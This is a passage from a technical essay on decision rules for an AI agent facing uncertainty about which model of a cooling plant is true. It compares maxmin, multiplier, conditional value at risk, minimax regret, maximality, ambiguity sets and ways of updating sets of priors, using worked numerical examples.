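In the cooling example with θ = 20, the worst p for New raises the weight on M3 from 0.05 to 0.83. New's expected utility under these weights is 14.3, and the penalty adds 42.0, for a total of 56.3. For Ask, which loses less under M3, the weight rises only to 0.29, and the total is 75.3.

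These are the same values that the smooth rule gave. To see why, let Z be the sum over m of w(m) × exp(−V(π, m)/θ), and let p* be the weights w(m) × exp(−V(π, m)/θ)/Z. For any p, rearranging the logarithms gives

sum over m of p(m) × V(π, m) + θ × R(p‖w) = θ × R(p‖p*) − θ × log Z.

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero when p = p*, so the minimum is −θ × log Z, which is the smooth rule's formula.

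The match depends on applying the penalty to weights over models. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2008) shows that a gambler who applies the multiplier rule directly to the colours in Ellsberg's urn obeys the sure-thing principle, so he cannot make the usual choices. He can make them if he applies the rule to the possible mixtures of balls and uses ordinary expected utility for the draw from each mixture.

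Maccheroni and colleagues doubted that any meaningful axiom would single out relative entropy among the possible penalties. Strzalecki found that three of Savage's axioms, including the sure-thing principle, do single it out when the agent's options may contain lotteries with known odds.

Multiplier agents violate certainty-independence, the condition that mixing every option with the same sure result doesn't change how the options rank. Suppose the cooling agent has a one-in-ten chance of carrying out its choice and otherwise gets 0. This divides all the utilities by ten, and with θ still at 20 the agent switches from Ask to New. A maxmin agent would still pick Old. A designer who rescales the utilities therefore has to rescale θ as well.

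Choosing θ is awkward, but Strzalecki points out that choices between urns can measure it. An agent whose utility equals the money it wins values a bet paying 100 on red at 50 if it knows that half the balls are red. If it doesn't know the mixture and its best guess is one half, it values the bet at only 13.7 when θ = 20. The designer may not dislike ambiguity that strongly. At θ = 45, where the agent is indifferent between New and Ask, it values the bet at about 26.6.

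The exponential formula can also let a very unlikely model determine the choice. Suppose an option yields 100 under every model except one, whose weight is one in a million. If the option's utility under that model is about −195, the formula with θ = 20 lowers its value from 100 to 75, while its expected utility falls by less than 0.001.

### Writing the catastrophe into the utility function

The Bayesian alternative is to follow Soares's advice and put the caution into the utilities, which lets the designer keep all the axioms of expected utility. If New scores −300 instead of 0 under M3, its expected utility is 75.5, and the agent asks the engineer because asking has an expected utility of 83.

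Strzalecki showed that if no choice involves known odds, a multiplier agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian with a more sharply curved utility function. For example, an agent with utility x and θ = 1 makes the same choices as one with utility −exp(−x) and no concern about ambiguity. An observer could not tell from its choices whether such an agent is averse to risk or distrusts its model.

A Bayesian with utility −exp(−x/20) values the 100-unit bet at 13.7 in both urns, so it would turn down excellent gambles even when nobody disputes the odds. The multiplier agent is equally cautious about the unknown urn but values the bet on the known one at 50. The utility function is therefore the right place to account for a designer's worry about failure itself, but not for doubts about whether 0.05 is the right weight.

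### Conditional value at risk over models

Banks often measure risk by *conditional value at risk*, also called expected shortfall, which is the average result over the worst fixed share of cases. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) applies it to an agent's uncertainty about models. The agent ranks the models from worst to best for a given policy and averages its expected utility over the worst models, up to a share s of the posterior weight.

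In the cooling example, the worst 20 per cent consists of M3 and M2, with weights 0.05 and 0.15. The average for New is (0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 70)/0.20 = 52.5. The average is 53.75 for Old and 55 for Ask, so the agent asks the engineer, but the margin is small. It would pick Old if s were below 15 per cent and New if s were above 25 per cent.

This rule is maxmin over a particular set of priors. The same average comes from

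min over p of [ sum over m of p(m) × V(π, m) ], where no p(m) may exceed w(m)/s.

With s at 20 per cent, no model's weight can grow more than fivefold, so M3 can have at most 0.25. The rule therefore satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and, like any maxmin rule with more than one prior, gives up full independence. It also gives the designer a way to build the set from the posterior. Van Oosten and Wang (2026) generalise the idea in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*. They distort the posterior by an amount that reflects the agent's dislike of ambiguity, which yields a set of distributions. They then judge each option by the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

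They also warn against calculating the expected shortfall under each model and averaging the results. Suppose a plant may suffer a loss of 100 and the designer looks at the worst 10 per cent of cases. If the chance of loss is known to be 10 per cent, the shortfall is 100. If the chance is equally likely to be 0 or 20 per cent, the shortfalls are 0 and 100, which average 50. The overall chance of loss is still 10 per cent, but the added uncertainty has halved the measured risk.

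Another problem is that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis average over chance within each model before looking at the tail, so a known 1 per cent chance of disaster that is the same under every model would get no extra weight. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead applies the risk measure to the agent's total return, which covers bad luck as well as bad models. The agent then no longer treats known and unknown odds differently.

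The experimental evidence is modest. In a small grid world, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis found almost no difference between cautious and neutral agents, perhaps because both soon learned how the world worked. In an option-pricing task, the agent that used conditional value at risk was overly cautious. With the exponential rule, the agent at the mildest setting was also overly cautious, while agents at two stronger settings behaved much like the neutral agent. Under the formula, stronger settings should produce more caution, so the training process seems to have mattered at least as much as the rule.

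### Minimax regret

Maxmin can go badly wrong when there is a disaster the agent cannot prevent. Suppose the designer adds a fourth model, in which an earthquake wrecks the plant and the utilities are −97 for New, −98 for Ask and −99 for Old. Maxmin now picks New, because its utility after an earthquake is one unit higher than Ask's, even though New is the action that fails under M3.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe this weakness and explain how *minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, avoids it. The regret of a policy under a model is the difference between the best utility available under that model and the utility the policy achieves. The agent chooses the policy that achieves

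min over π of ( max over m of [ max over π′ of V(π′, m) − V(π, m) ] ).

| Action | Regret under M1 | Regret under M2 | Regret under M3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Old | 40 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Ask | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent asks the engineer, and the earthquake changes nothing, since no action's regret under that model exceeds 2.

Regret also accounts for the size of a mistake, because it multiplies the chance of an error by the loss the error causes. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) discusses doctors who must choose between two treatments after a trial. A conventional significance test limits the chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment, usually to 5 per cent, regardless of how much patients would lose from the error. Judged by regret, choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial comes much closer to the best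 possible choice than the common tests do.

Anderson and Zachary compared the worst-case rule (maxmin) with minimax regret on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 for maxmin and 0.329 for minimax regret, while minimising expected cost would give 0.325. Minimax regret therefore came close to the best result without using the probabilities. The test favours it, however, because a rule that treats all scenarios alike should do well when they are equally likely. In AI, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimax regret as a remedy for agents that learn a goal that fits their training but not the wider world.

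The standard objection is that regret violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option the agent does not choose should not change its choice among the others. A vendor might offer an overdriven version of the new setting, which yields 150 under M1, 0 under M2 and −1,000 under M3. Its largest regret is 1,050, so the agent does not choose it. But it raises the best available utility under M1 from 100 to 150, which raises Ask's largest regret to 60. New's largest regret is still 50, so the agent switches from Ask to New, and a vendor could use this to sell the new setting.

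By contrast, *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that a maxmin agent's ranking of two options never depends on what else is available. Anderson and Zachary prove that under almost every rule based on regret, it can. Making a third option better under one model can add the same amount to the regrets of the other two under that model. If such additions never change how the two compare, a unit of regret under any given model must always have the same weight, however large the regrets are. A continuous rule with this property minimises a weighted average of the regrets, which is the same as maximising expected utility with those weights.

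Minimax regret can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three options yield payoffs of (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) under three models. In pairwise choices, an agent that minimises its largest regret prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

Defenders of regret rely on a weaker axiom, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also adopts. Adding an option that the agent does not choose must not change its choice if, under every model, some existing option is at least as good. The axiom does not cover the overdriven setting, because that setting is the best option under M1. A reviewer can therefore look for options that are best under some model but that no sensible person would choose, and remove them before the agent calculates its regrets.

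Anderson and Zachary give another example that counts against both maxmin and minimax regret. Under scenario A, each of two identical projects costs 3 if it goes ahead and nothing if it does not. Under scenario B, each costs nothing if it goes ahead and 4 if it does not. A planner who considers one project alone approves it, because the worst cost is then 3 instead of 4. A planner who considers both together approves only one, because the worst total is 4 for one project, 6 for two and 8 for none. An agent using either rule may therefore choose differently depending on whether it considers its decisions separately or together. An agent that minimises expected cost avoids this problem, because the expected total cost is the sum of the projects' expected costs.

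### Maximality

*Maximality* turns Bewley's incomplete ranking into a rule of choice. Given a set W of weights, the agent rules out a policy π if some other policy π′ satisfies

V(π′, w) > V(π, w) for every w in W.

Every other action is permissible, so the rule violates completeness. If W contains every possible set of weights, the cooling agent may take any of its three actions. The rule selects New alone only if the limit on M3's weight is below 0.20. For limits between 0.20 and about 0.72, it permits both New and Ask.

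Maximality avoids inventing a preference that the evidence does not support. If the experts agree that one option is better, the agent follows them, and if they disagree, the designer can see that the choice must rest on something other than the evidence. The objection is that the experts will disagree about almost everything that matters. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that unanimous rankings are of little use, since the agent must choose even when the experts disagree. They present a worst-case rule as a cautious way to complete the ranking.

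The gap matters in practice for an AI agent, because something in its code will break the tie. If the agent takes the first permissible action on its list, it may try the new setting only because of the list's order. Handing the decision to a person is a more sensible way to break ties, as long as someone is available to decide.

### Matching the rule to the decision

| Rule and setting | New | Old | Ask | Choice | Condition given up |
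|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 90.5 | 58.75 | 83 | New | None |
| Expected utility, failure scored −300 | 75.5 | 58.75 | 83 | Ask | None |
| Maxmin over the three models | 0 | 50 | 40 | Old | Independence |
| Hurwicz, a = 0.5 | 50 | 55 | 65 | Ask | Uncertainty aversion |
| Exponential smooth or multiplier, θ = 20 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 75.3 | Ask | Certainty-independence |
| Worst 20% of posterior weight | 52.5 | 53.75 | 55 | Ask | Independence |
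| Minimax regret (lowest wins) | 50 | 40 | 10 | Ask | Irrelevant alternatives |
| Maximality, weight on M3 at most 0.30 | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed | New or Ask | Completeness |

The rules agree on Ask partly because of their settings, since every rule with an adjustable number can also pick New or Old. The Hurwicz and multiplier rules pick Ask over a wide range of settings, but conditional value at risk picks it only between 15 and 25 per cent. A designer who prefers conditional value at risk therefore needs to justify the exact percentage.

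The choice depends largely on what the designer knows about the weights. If they come from long experience with similar plants, using Hurwicz or minimax regret would waste that information, because neither rule uses weights. The smooth rule suits a designer who has weights but only partly trusts them, and maxmin over a set of priors suits one who has only a range. Leaving out weights does not avoid arbitrary choices either. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who avoid probabilities often rely instead on a few scenarios chosen just as arbitrarily.

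Maxmin is the natural choice against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and can bring about the worst model. Against a less powerful opponent, such as a seller who can add options to the menu, the designer should avoid minimax regret or screen the options first. If the seller can influence the evidence, they can manipulate every rule that relies on the posterior. For example, under the 20 per cent rule, a seller who persuades the agent to lower its weight on M3 from 0.05 to 0.01 also lowers the cap on that weight from 0.25 to 0.05.

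Minimax regret may misjudge irreversible mistakes. It treats the regret of 40 for keeping the old setting under M1 as nearly as serious as the regret of 50 for a failure under M3. Yet keeping the old setting may lose only a month's gains, because the agent can switch next month if the evidence improves, whereas nobody can undo the ruin of a plant. The designer should correct the utilities for this difference before choosing any rule. If failure is still catastrophic and its probability is in doubt, the designer can represent its severity with a low utility and the doubt with a range of weights on M3.

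Missed gains are a reason not to plan for the worst case. By the agent's own weights, keeping the old setting averages 31.75 less than New, and asking the engineer averages 7.5 less. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) favours averaging over models because planning for the worst case often makes an agent too conservative. This argument is strongest for an agent that makes many small decisions whose errors are independent. Errors across a hundred plants of the same design are not independent, because if M3 is true of one plant it is probably true of all, and the new setting would then fail in every plant at once.

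## Choosing the set of plausible models

Maxmin keeps the old setting if M3 is in the cooling agent's set and switches to the new one otherwise. Choosing the set is therefore most of the decision, even after a designer has settled on maxmin. Some methods build the set by picking models one at a time from the agent's posterior. Others start from a reference distribution and include every distribution close to it.

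### Selecting models by posterior weight

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps its k most probable models, m₁ to m_k, where k is the smallest number for which

w(m₁) + … + w(m_k) > β.

With β = 0.90, the cooling agent keeps M1 and M2, whose combined weight is 0.95, and picks New. With β = 0.97, it also needs M3 and picks Old. The choice switches at β = 0.95, and no value of β makes the agent ask the engineer.

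Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a different set for a guardrail, which blocks an action if any model in the set gives it too high a probability of harm. The set contains the model ranked n if

w(m_n) ≥ α × [w(m₁) + … + w(m_n)].

In other words, to enter the set, a model must have at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. M1 always qualifies. M2's share is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, and M3's is 0.05, so M3 enters if α is 0.05 or less. The set is always finite, because each new member raises the set's total weight by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1.

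The two sets treat a long list of unlikely models differently. Suppose the agent divides M3's weight equally among 50 versions of the failure, each with weight 0.001. With β = 0.97 the first set includes 21 of them, but with α = 0.05 the second includes none.

Splitting a likely model can matter just as much. If M1 is split into 20 nearly identical versions with weight 0.04 each, M2 and M3 become the two most probable models. M3 is then in the set even with β = 0.90, and the agent switches from New to Old even though none of its predictions has changed. The designer should merge models that make nearly the same predictions before ranking them. Both papers prove safety results for agents that use these sets, provided the true model has positive prior weight.

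### Balls around a reference distribution

A ball contains every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of a reference distribution. Here the reference is the posterior w. The *total variation* distance between w and another set of weights p is

TV(p, w) = ½ × [ sum over m of |p(m) − w(m)| ].

A ball of radius ρ therefore allows up to ρ of the weight to move between models. For all three actions, moving weight from M1 to M3 lowers expected utility the most. For ρ up to 0.80, the worst-case expected utility is 90.5 − 100ρ for New, 83 − 50ρ for Ask and 58.75 − 10ρ for Old. The agent picks New if ρ is below 0.15, Ask if it is between 0.15 and about 0.61, and Old if it is higher.

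Another common choice is relative entropy, also called *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which gives the ball R(p‖w) ≤ C. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) shows that the worst distribution in this ball has the same form as under the multiplier rule, except that the radius determines θ. It also proves that, among a broad family of divergences, only relative entropy ensures that an agent with a fixed penalty reaches the same worst-case distribution whether it processes its data in one batch or two.

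Unlike a KL ball, a total variation ball can include distributions that give weight to a model that has none in the reference distribution. The designer can forbid this, as *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) does by never adding outcomes that the reference model rules out.

The *Wasserstein distance* takes into account how similar the models are. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement is measured as the weight moved times the distance between the two models. Suppose M2 lies halfway between M1 and M3, one unit from each. For a given Wasserstein distance, moving weight from M2 to M3 then harms New most, but moving it from M1 to M2 harms Ask most. This distance suits a designer who can say which models resemble each other, though the designer must also justify the distances between models.

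The designer can also state constraints directly, such as an upper limit on M3's weight. The table compares the other sets with one that has such a limit and keeps the weights of M1 and M2 in their ratio of 16 to 3.

| Set | New | Ask | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable models, up to β | β below 0.95 | Never | β 0.95 or more |
| Models with a share of at least α | α above 0.05 | Never | α 0.05 or less |
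| Total variation ball | Radius below 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.61 | Above 0.61 |
| KL ball | Radius below 0.18 | 0.18 to 1.33 | Above 1.33 |
| Wasserstein ball | Radius below 0.23 | 0.23 to 1.08 | Above 1.08 |
| Upper limit on M3's weight | Limit below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.72 | Above 0.72 |

The radii are on different scales, so a radius of 0.20 does not mean the same amount of caution in every row. The last four sets change the choice gradually because they limit how much weight M3 can have, rather than including or excluding it entirely.

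The shape of a set matters too. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several shapes for agents that learn from a fixed body of data, each built from sampled estimates of each action's value. A *box* takes each action's range separately, while a *convex hull* preserves which values occur together. In the earlier example with a shutdown option, the cooling agent could guarantee 52.5 by mixing the old setting with a shutdown. Under a box, this hedge guarantees only 47.5, because the box allows both actions to have their lowest values at once.

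Computation also limits the choice of shape for the set. In robust planning, the set usually contains possible probabilities of moving from one state to the next. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a proof that finding the worst case for even a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for all such sets is unlikely to exist. The proof uses a problem in which the agent receives reward only in the starting state, so the worst transitions keep it away from that state for as long as possible. Finding those transitions would reveal whether a network has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, a problem known to be NP-hard. Planners therefore often use sets that let the probabilities vary separately at each step.

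### Choosing a radius for coverage

The usual justification for a radius is coverage, meaning that the set contains the truth with some stated probability. Suppose the cooling agent's weights come from 100 similar plants that tried the new setting, of which 80 behaved as in M1, 15 as in M2 and 5 as in M3. By a standard inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed proportions of K types in a sample of n differ from the true ones in total variation by at most

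√( log[(2^K − 2)/δ] / (2n) ).

For three types, 100 plants and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.155, so the agent asks the engineer. With the same proportions from 120 plants, the radius would be 0.141, and the agent would pick New. The choice thus depends on the amount of evidence as well as its averages, which is an advantage over using a posterior alone.

These regions can be very cautious when there are many possible outcomes. If the designer sorted the plants into ten types instead of three, a radius of 0.15 would require 221 plants. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) identifies this growth in the data required as an important limitation in planning problems with many states. Its alternative is a Bayesian credible region, the smallest ball around the average model that contains, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability. According to *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019),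 such regions can be much less conservative if the prior is informative. But this is little help to a designer who chose to use a set of models because no prior was defensible.

Even with the same data and the same 95 per cent target, two methods can give different radii. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes two for KL balls, using the divergence R(w‖p) of the observed proportions from the candidate ones. The first assumes that 2n × R(w‖p) follows the chi-squared distribution, which is exact only as the sample grows without limit. For 100 plants and three types it gives a radius of 0.030. The second uses the bound

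probability that R(w‖p) exceeds r ≤ (n + 1)^K × exp(−nr),

which holds for every sample size and gives 0.168. With the divergence taken in this direction, the cooling agent switches from New to Ask at a radius of about 0.11. It would therefore pick New under the first method and Ask under the second.

Designers can also set a coverage target when they define the set by summary statistics. *Harmonizing SAA and DRO* (2025) starts from a set defined by means and covariances, then estimates how much weight to give it so that the final set contains the true distribution at a stated confidence level. Too much weight makes the decision overly conservative.

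### What a coverage guarantee assumes

The calculation for the 100 plants assumes that their results are independent, that the agent's plant is like them, and that somebody has tried the action. Cohen and Hutter object that earlier work on robust planning requires approximate knowledge of every transition, which an agent could get only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

*Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) studies a seller who faces demand that depends on the price and has data for only some prices. The radius needed for the set of plausible models to contain the true one has one term that depends on the confidence level and another that grows with the largest gap between an untested price and the nearest tested one. Collecting more data at the same prices does not reduce that gap. The theorem also assumes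 that demand changes smoothly with price, and a similar assumption may not hold for an AI agent's worst failures.

A guarantee may also hold on average but not in the case at hand. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) gives an upper bound on the expected loss from a decision without assuming the distribution's form, but its guarantee is an average over situations and calibration samples. If the permitted failure rate is at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases, the set of plausible distributions includes every distribution. A failure rate of one in a thousand therefore requires at least 1,000 calibration cases to exclude any distribution.

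Good average results can hide frequent failures. In an experiment in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), one method's sets contained the right answer 90.7 per cent of the time on average but reached the required coverage in only 74.5 per cent of trials. Bengio and colleagues found a related problem in their guardrail. With a large α, the highest estimate in the set was at least the true probability of harm more often than their theorem guaranteed. But for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the highest estimate was usually too low. The overestimates came from safer actions, where they were of little use.

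*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) points out that coverage for each fixed action does not imply coverage for the action that looks best on the same data. If ten actions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of looking better than they are, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent, and an optimiser will tend to pick it. The coverage guarantee must therefore hold for all available actions at once, or the designer must test the chosen action on fresh data.

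In other respects, coverage is a stricter requirement than a designer needs. The agent needs a reliable lower bound on the utility of its actions, and a set can provide one without containing the true model. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* notes that a smaller ball of distributions can give the same statistical guarantee even if it has no chance of covering the true distribution.

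*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrates the bound directly. For each candidate radius of the set of plausible models, the method finds the best decision and its worst-case loss, then checks on separate batches of data how often the average loss stays within that worst case. It accepts only radii that succeed in at least 90 per cent of the batches. The test is attractive for an AI agent, but the batches must resemble the conditions in which the agent will work.

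Much recent work lets the radius vary with the situation. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a system to predict a high quantile of its own forecast error and uses that as the radius, with separate penalties to keep it from growing too large or collapsing. The experiments in *Scalable Robust MCTS* use a known true model and set the radius large enough to include it. This shows how well the planner performs when the set contains the true model, but nobody can choose a radius that way after deployment.

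### Models that the data cannot tell apart

Economists often justify a radius by asking how hard the alternatives are to distinguish from the reference model. Suppose a statistical test picks whichever of two models makes the data more probable. Its *detection error probability* is its chance of picking the wrong model, averaged over the cases where each model is true. This is one half if the models make identical predictions and falls towards zero as they become easier to tell apart. The designer keeps every alternative whose detection error probability against the reference model exceeds some limit, such as 0.10.

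Suppose the new setting fails in 5 per cent of plants under the reference model and in 25 per cent under an alternative. With results from 10 plants, the detection error probability is about 0.17, so the alternative stays in the set. With 50 plants it is about 0.02, and the alternative drops out. The cooling agent would ask the engineer at a failure rate of 25 per cent, so results from the extra 40 plants could change its choice.

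*Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* extends the idea to future data. The designer chooses a future date and acceptable error rates for a test of the model on that date, and these determine the KL radius. Error rates are easier to discuss than a radius such as 0.18.

This justification assumes that a model deserves attention if the data cannot rule it out, even when there is no reason to believe it. It also works badly for actions nobody has tried. If two models agree about the old setting and disagree about the new one, their detection error probability is one half for as long as the agent keeps the old setting. A designer who applied the test strictly would have to include every such model, however far-fetched.

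### A penalty for leaving the set

All of these sets end at a sharp boundary, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues soften with their penalty for distance from the set. They distinguish *structured* models, which the designer can defend on substantive grounds, from *unstructured* ones, which serve only to test what happens if the structured models are slightly wrong. If Q is the set of structured models, E_p(u) is expected utility under p and relative entropy measures the distance, the agent ranks actions by

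min over p of [ E_p(u) + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) ].

A lower λ means more fear of misspecification. The formula simplifies to

min over q in Q of [ −λ × log E_q(exp(−u/λ)) ],

so the agent never has to search through the unstructured models. It applies the multiplier rule to each structured model and takes the worst result.

In the cooling example, suppose Q again limits M3's weight to 0.10, so that plain maxmin picks New. With λ = 20, New is worth 44.3, Ask 70.8 and Old 58.0, so the agent asks the engineer. It switches to New when λ rises above about 87. The limit of 0.10 still affects the choice, but the agent no longer treats a weight of 0.11 as impossible.

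Like the multiplier rule, this rule gives up certainty-independence, one of the axioms behind maxmin. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their framework, an agent that keeps this axiom must trust its structured models completely. Someone who worries about misspecification therefore has a reason to give it up.

The penalty does not protect against events to which every structured model gives zero probability, because relative entropy is infinite if p allows an event that q rules out. If no model includes a coolant leak, the agent will ignore leaks at every λ. A distance that allows new events, such as Wasserstein distance, can help, but only with outcomes that the designer can list.

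### Whether the set is as arbitrary as a prior

A sceptic will say that all this replaces one unsupported number with another. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) raises this objection to KL balls. Because the balls are abstract objects, neither intuition nor expert knowledge helps to set their size, and calibration seems possible only case by case. It is also unclear whether every distribution in the ball corresponds to some prior and likelihood that a person might hold.

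A partial reply is to plot each action's best and worst expected loss against the radius, as Watson and Holmes do, instead of committing to one value. The designer of the cooling agent need not defend a total variation radius of exactly 0.30, because any radius between 0.15 and 0.61 leads to Ask. *Fuz-RL* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning, similarly uses a series of nested sets instead of a single radius.

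But a Bayesian can vary the prior in the same way. In the cooling example, both approaches require knowing whether M3's weight is above or below 0.20. The set has an advantage only when the evidence doesn't settle this, because a set can record that the question is open, while a single prior must fall on one side. Maxmin still settles the question by using the worst end of the set, which the designer has to defend.

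*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) gives a formula that separates what the evidence shows from how cautious the agent is. The agent takes the set P of distributions that fit its information and shrinks it towards a central point, the Steiner point, until it is a fraction ε of its original size. If ε is 1, the agent uses all of P, and if ε is 0, it maximises expected utility at the centre. Suppose the evidence shows only that M3's weight is between 0 and 0.30, with M1 and M2 in their usual ratio. The centre is then 0.15, and the worst weight after shrinking is 0.15 + 0.15ε. The agent picks New if ε is below one third and Ask if it is above. The choice of ε is still a matter of taste, but a reviewer can question it separately from the range.

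A deeper version of the objection is that maxmin's result depends on how the designer divides uncertainty between the set and its members. Suppose the designer merges M2 and M3 into a single model N, under which the plant behaves as in M2 with probability 0.75 and as in M3 with probability 0.25. N has a weight of 0.20 and gives expected utilities of 52.5 for New, 53.75 for Old and 55 for Ask. An agent that applies maxmin to M1 and N picks Ask. It picks Old if the designer keeps all three models separate, and New if the designer merges all three. The agent's overall probabilities are the same each time, so a Bayesian picks New in every case.

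Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about the probabilities within a model from doubt about the weights on different models. Their distinction suggests that a model should contain whatever would still vary if the agent knew how the plant worked, such as the daily load on the cooling system. The models in the set should then differ on fixed facts that the agent does not know. Whether the plant suits the new setting is a fixed fact, so M2 and M3 should be separate models.

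This helps, but it does not settle every case. If 5 in 100 similar plants have failed, the designer has a frequency for the unknown fact and could reasonably treat it as ordinary risk. The objection therefore refutes the claim that sets avoid arbitrary choices. Some sets are still less arbitrary than others, just as some priors are better than others even though none is perfect. A reviewer can ask the designer to merge or split the models in other sensible ways and check whether the agent's choice changes.

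### Signs that a set is too small or too large

A set is probably too small if events keep occurring to which every model in it assigns very low probability, or if its worst-case values fail to hold on fresh data more often than intended. Leaving out a model that a competent engineer takes seriously is another warning sign. But Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if the set allows too many kinds of error, little of value may remain to say about the decision. Every action may then have nearly the same worst value, or the agent may make the same choice whatever it observes. The least-favourable prior may also be one that nobody could believe.

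Bengio and colleagues saw both failures in tests of their guardrail. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold counted as a fatal explosion. With α close to 1, the set was so small that the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but little reward. In this small problem, no setting of α gave a clear advantage over a guardrail that averaged over the posterior. Intermediate values did about as well, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

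More data can shrink a set, but often slowly. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses held-out data to certify a region that contains all but a small share of outcomes. The smallest share the method can certify as left outside falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. A designer worried about a one-in-a-million failure will have to rely on engineering knowledge of how the plant can fail, because data alone will not produce a useful set.

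## Updating the set when evidence arrives

An agent with one prior learns by applying Bayes' rule, but an agent with a set of priors must also decide which of them to keep. Agents that use different rules for this decision can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

Suppose the designer of the cooling agent knows only that the weight on M3, the model under which the new setting fails, is between 0 and 0.30. The weights on M1 and M2 keep their usual ratio of 16 to 3, so maxmin picks Ask. The agent then runs a short trial of the new setting, which the plant passes with probability 0.9 under M1 and M2 and 0.5 under M3.

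### Conditioning every prior

The standard method applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keeps all the results. It is called *prior-by-prior updating*, full Bayesian updating or the generalised Bayes rule. If the plant passes, a prior that gave M3 a weight of w now gives it

0.5w / [0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w].

This ranges from 0 when w is 0 to 0.19 when w is 0.30. The whole range is now below 0.20, so the agent switches to New. If the plant fails the trial, the range becomes 0 to 0.68, and the agent still asks the engineer.

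*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives this method from axioms about choice. The method also fits well with maxmin. Suppose someone offers the agent a contract before the trial that yields the utility of some action if the plant passes and a sure amount x if it fails. If the contract is worth x to the agent, then x is a natural value for that action once the plant has passed. For a maxmin agent, this x is the action's lowest expected utility over the updated priors.

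### Keeping the priors that predicted best

Prior-by-prior updating keeps every prior, however badly it predicted the evidence. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) gives axioms for *maximum-likelihood updating*, which keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. If the plant passes its trial, the prior that predicted this best is the one that gives M3 zero probability, so the agent becomes certain that M3 is false. If it has deleted the other priors, it will stay certain of this however often the plant later fails.

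A milder version keeps every prior that assigns the evidence at least α times the highest probability assigned by any prior in the set. Setting α to 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating, and setting it to 0 gives prior-by-prior updating. With α = 0.8, the cooling agent keeps all its priors after a pass. After a failure, it keeps only those that gave M3 a probability of at least 0.19, and its updated probability for M3 ranges from 0.54 to 0.68.

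*Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) shows how both versions can go wrong. Two urns each contain a black ball, a white ball and a third ball that is either black or white. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in the known urn, but nobody knows how it was chosen in the unknown urn. A bet pays 10 if the next ball drawn is black. A maxmin agent that admits every prior values this bet at 5 on the known urn and 3.33 on the unknown one. It then sees one black ball drawn from each urn and replaced. With α = 0.8, it keeps only those priors for the unknown urn that gave a black third ball a probability of at least 0.6, and updates them to a range of 0.75 to 1. The bet is now worth 5.56 on the known urn and 5.83 on the unknown one, so the agent now prefers the unknown urn even though it saw the same evidence from both.

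This happens because extreme priors make the strongest predictions, so those that turn out right have the highest likelihood. An agent that started with a narrower range of 0.25 to 0.75 for a black third ball would value the bet on the unknown urn at 4.17 before the draw and 5.24 after it. It would be less pessimistic than the other agent before the draw but more pessimistic afterwards. Any α below 0.75 prevents the reversal in this example, but Heyen proves that for every α above 0, some urn and sequence of draws will produce one. Prior-by-prior updating avoids the problem because if one set contains another before the update, it still does afterwards.

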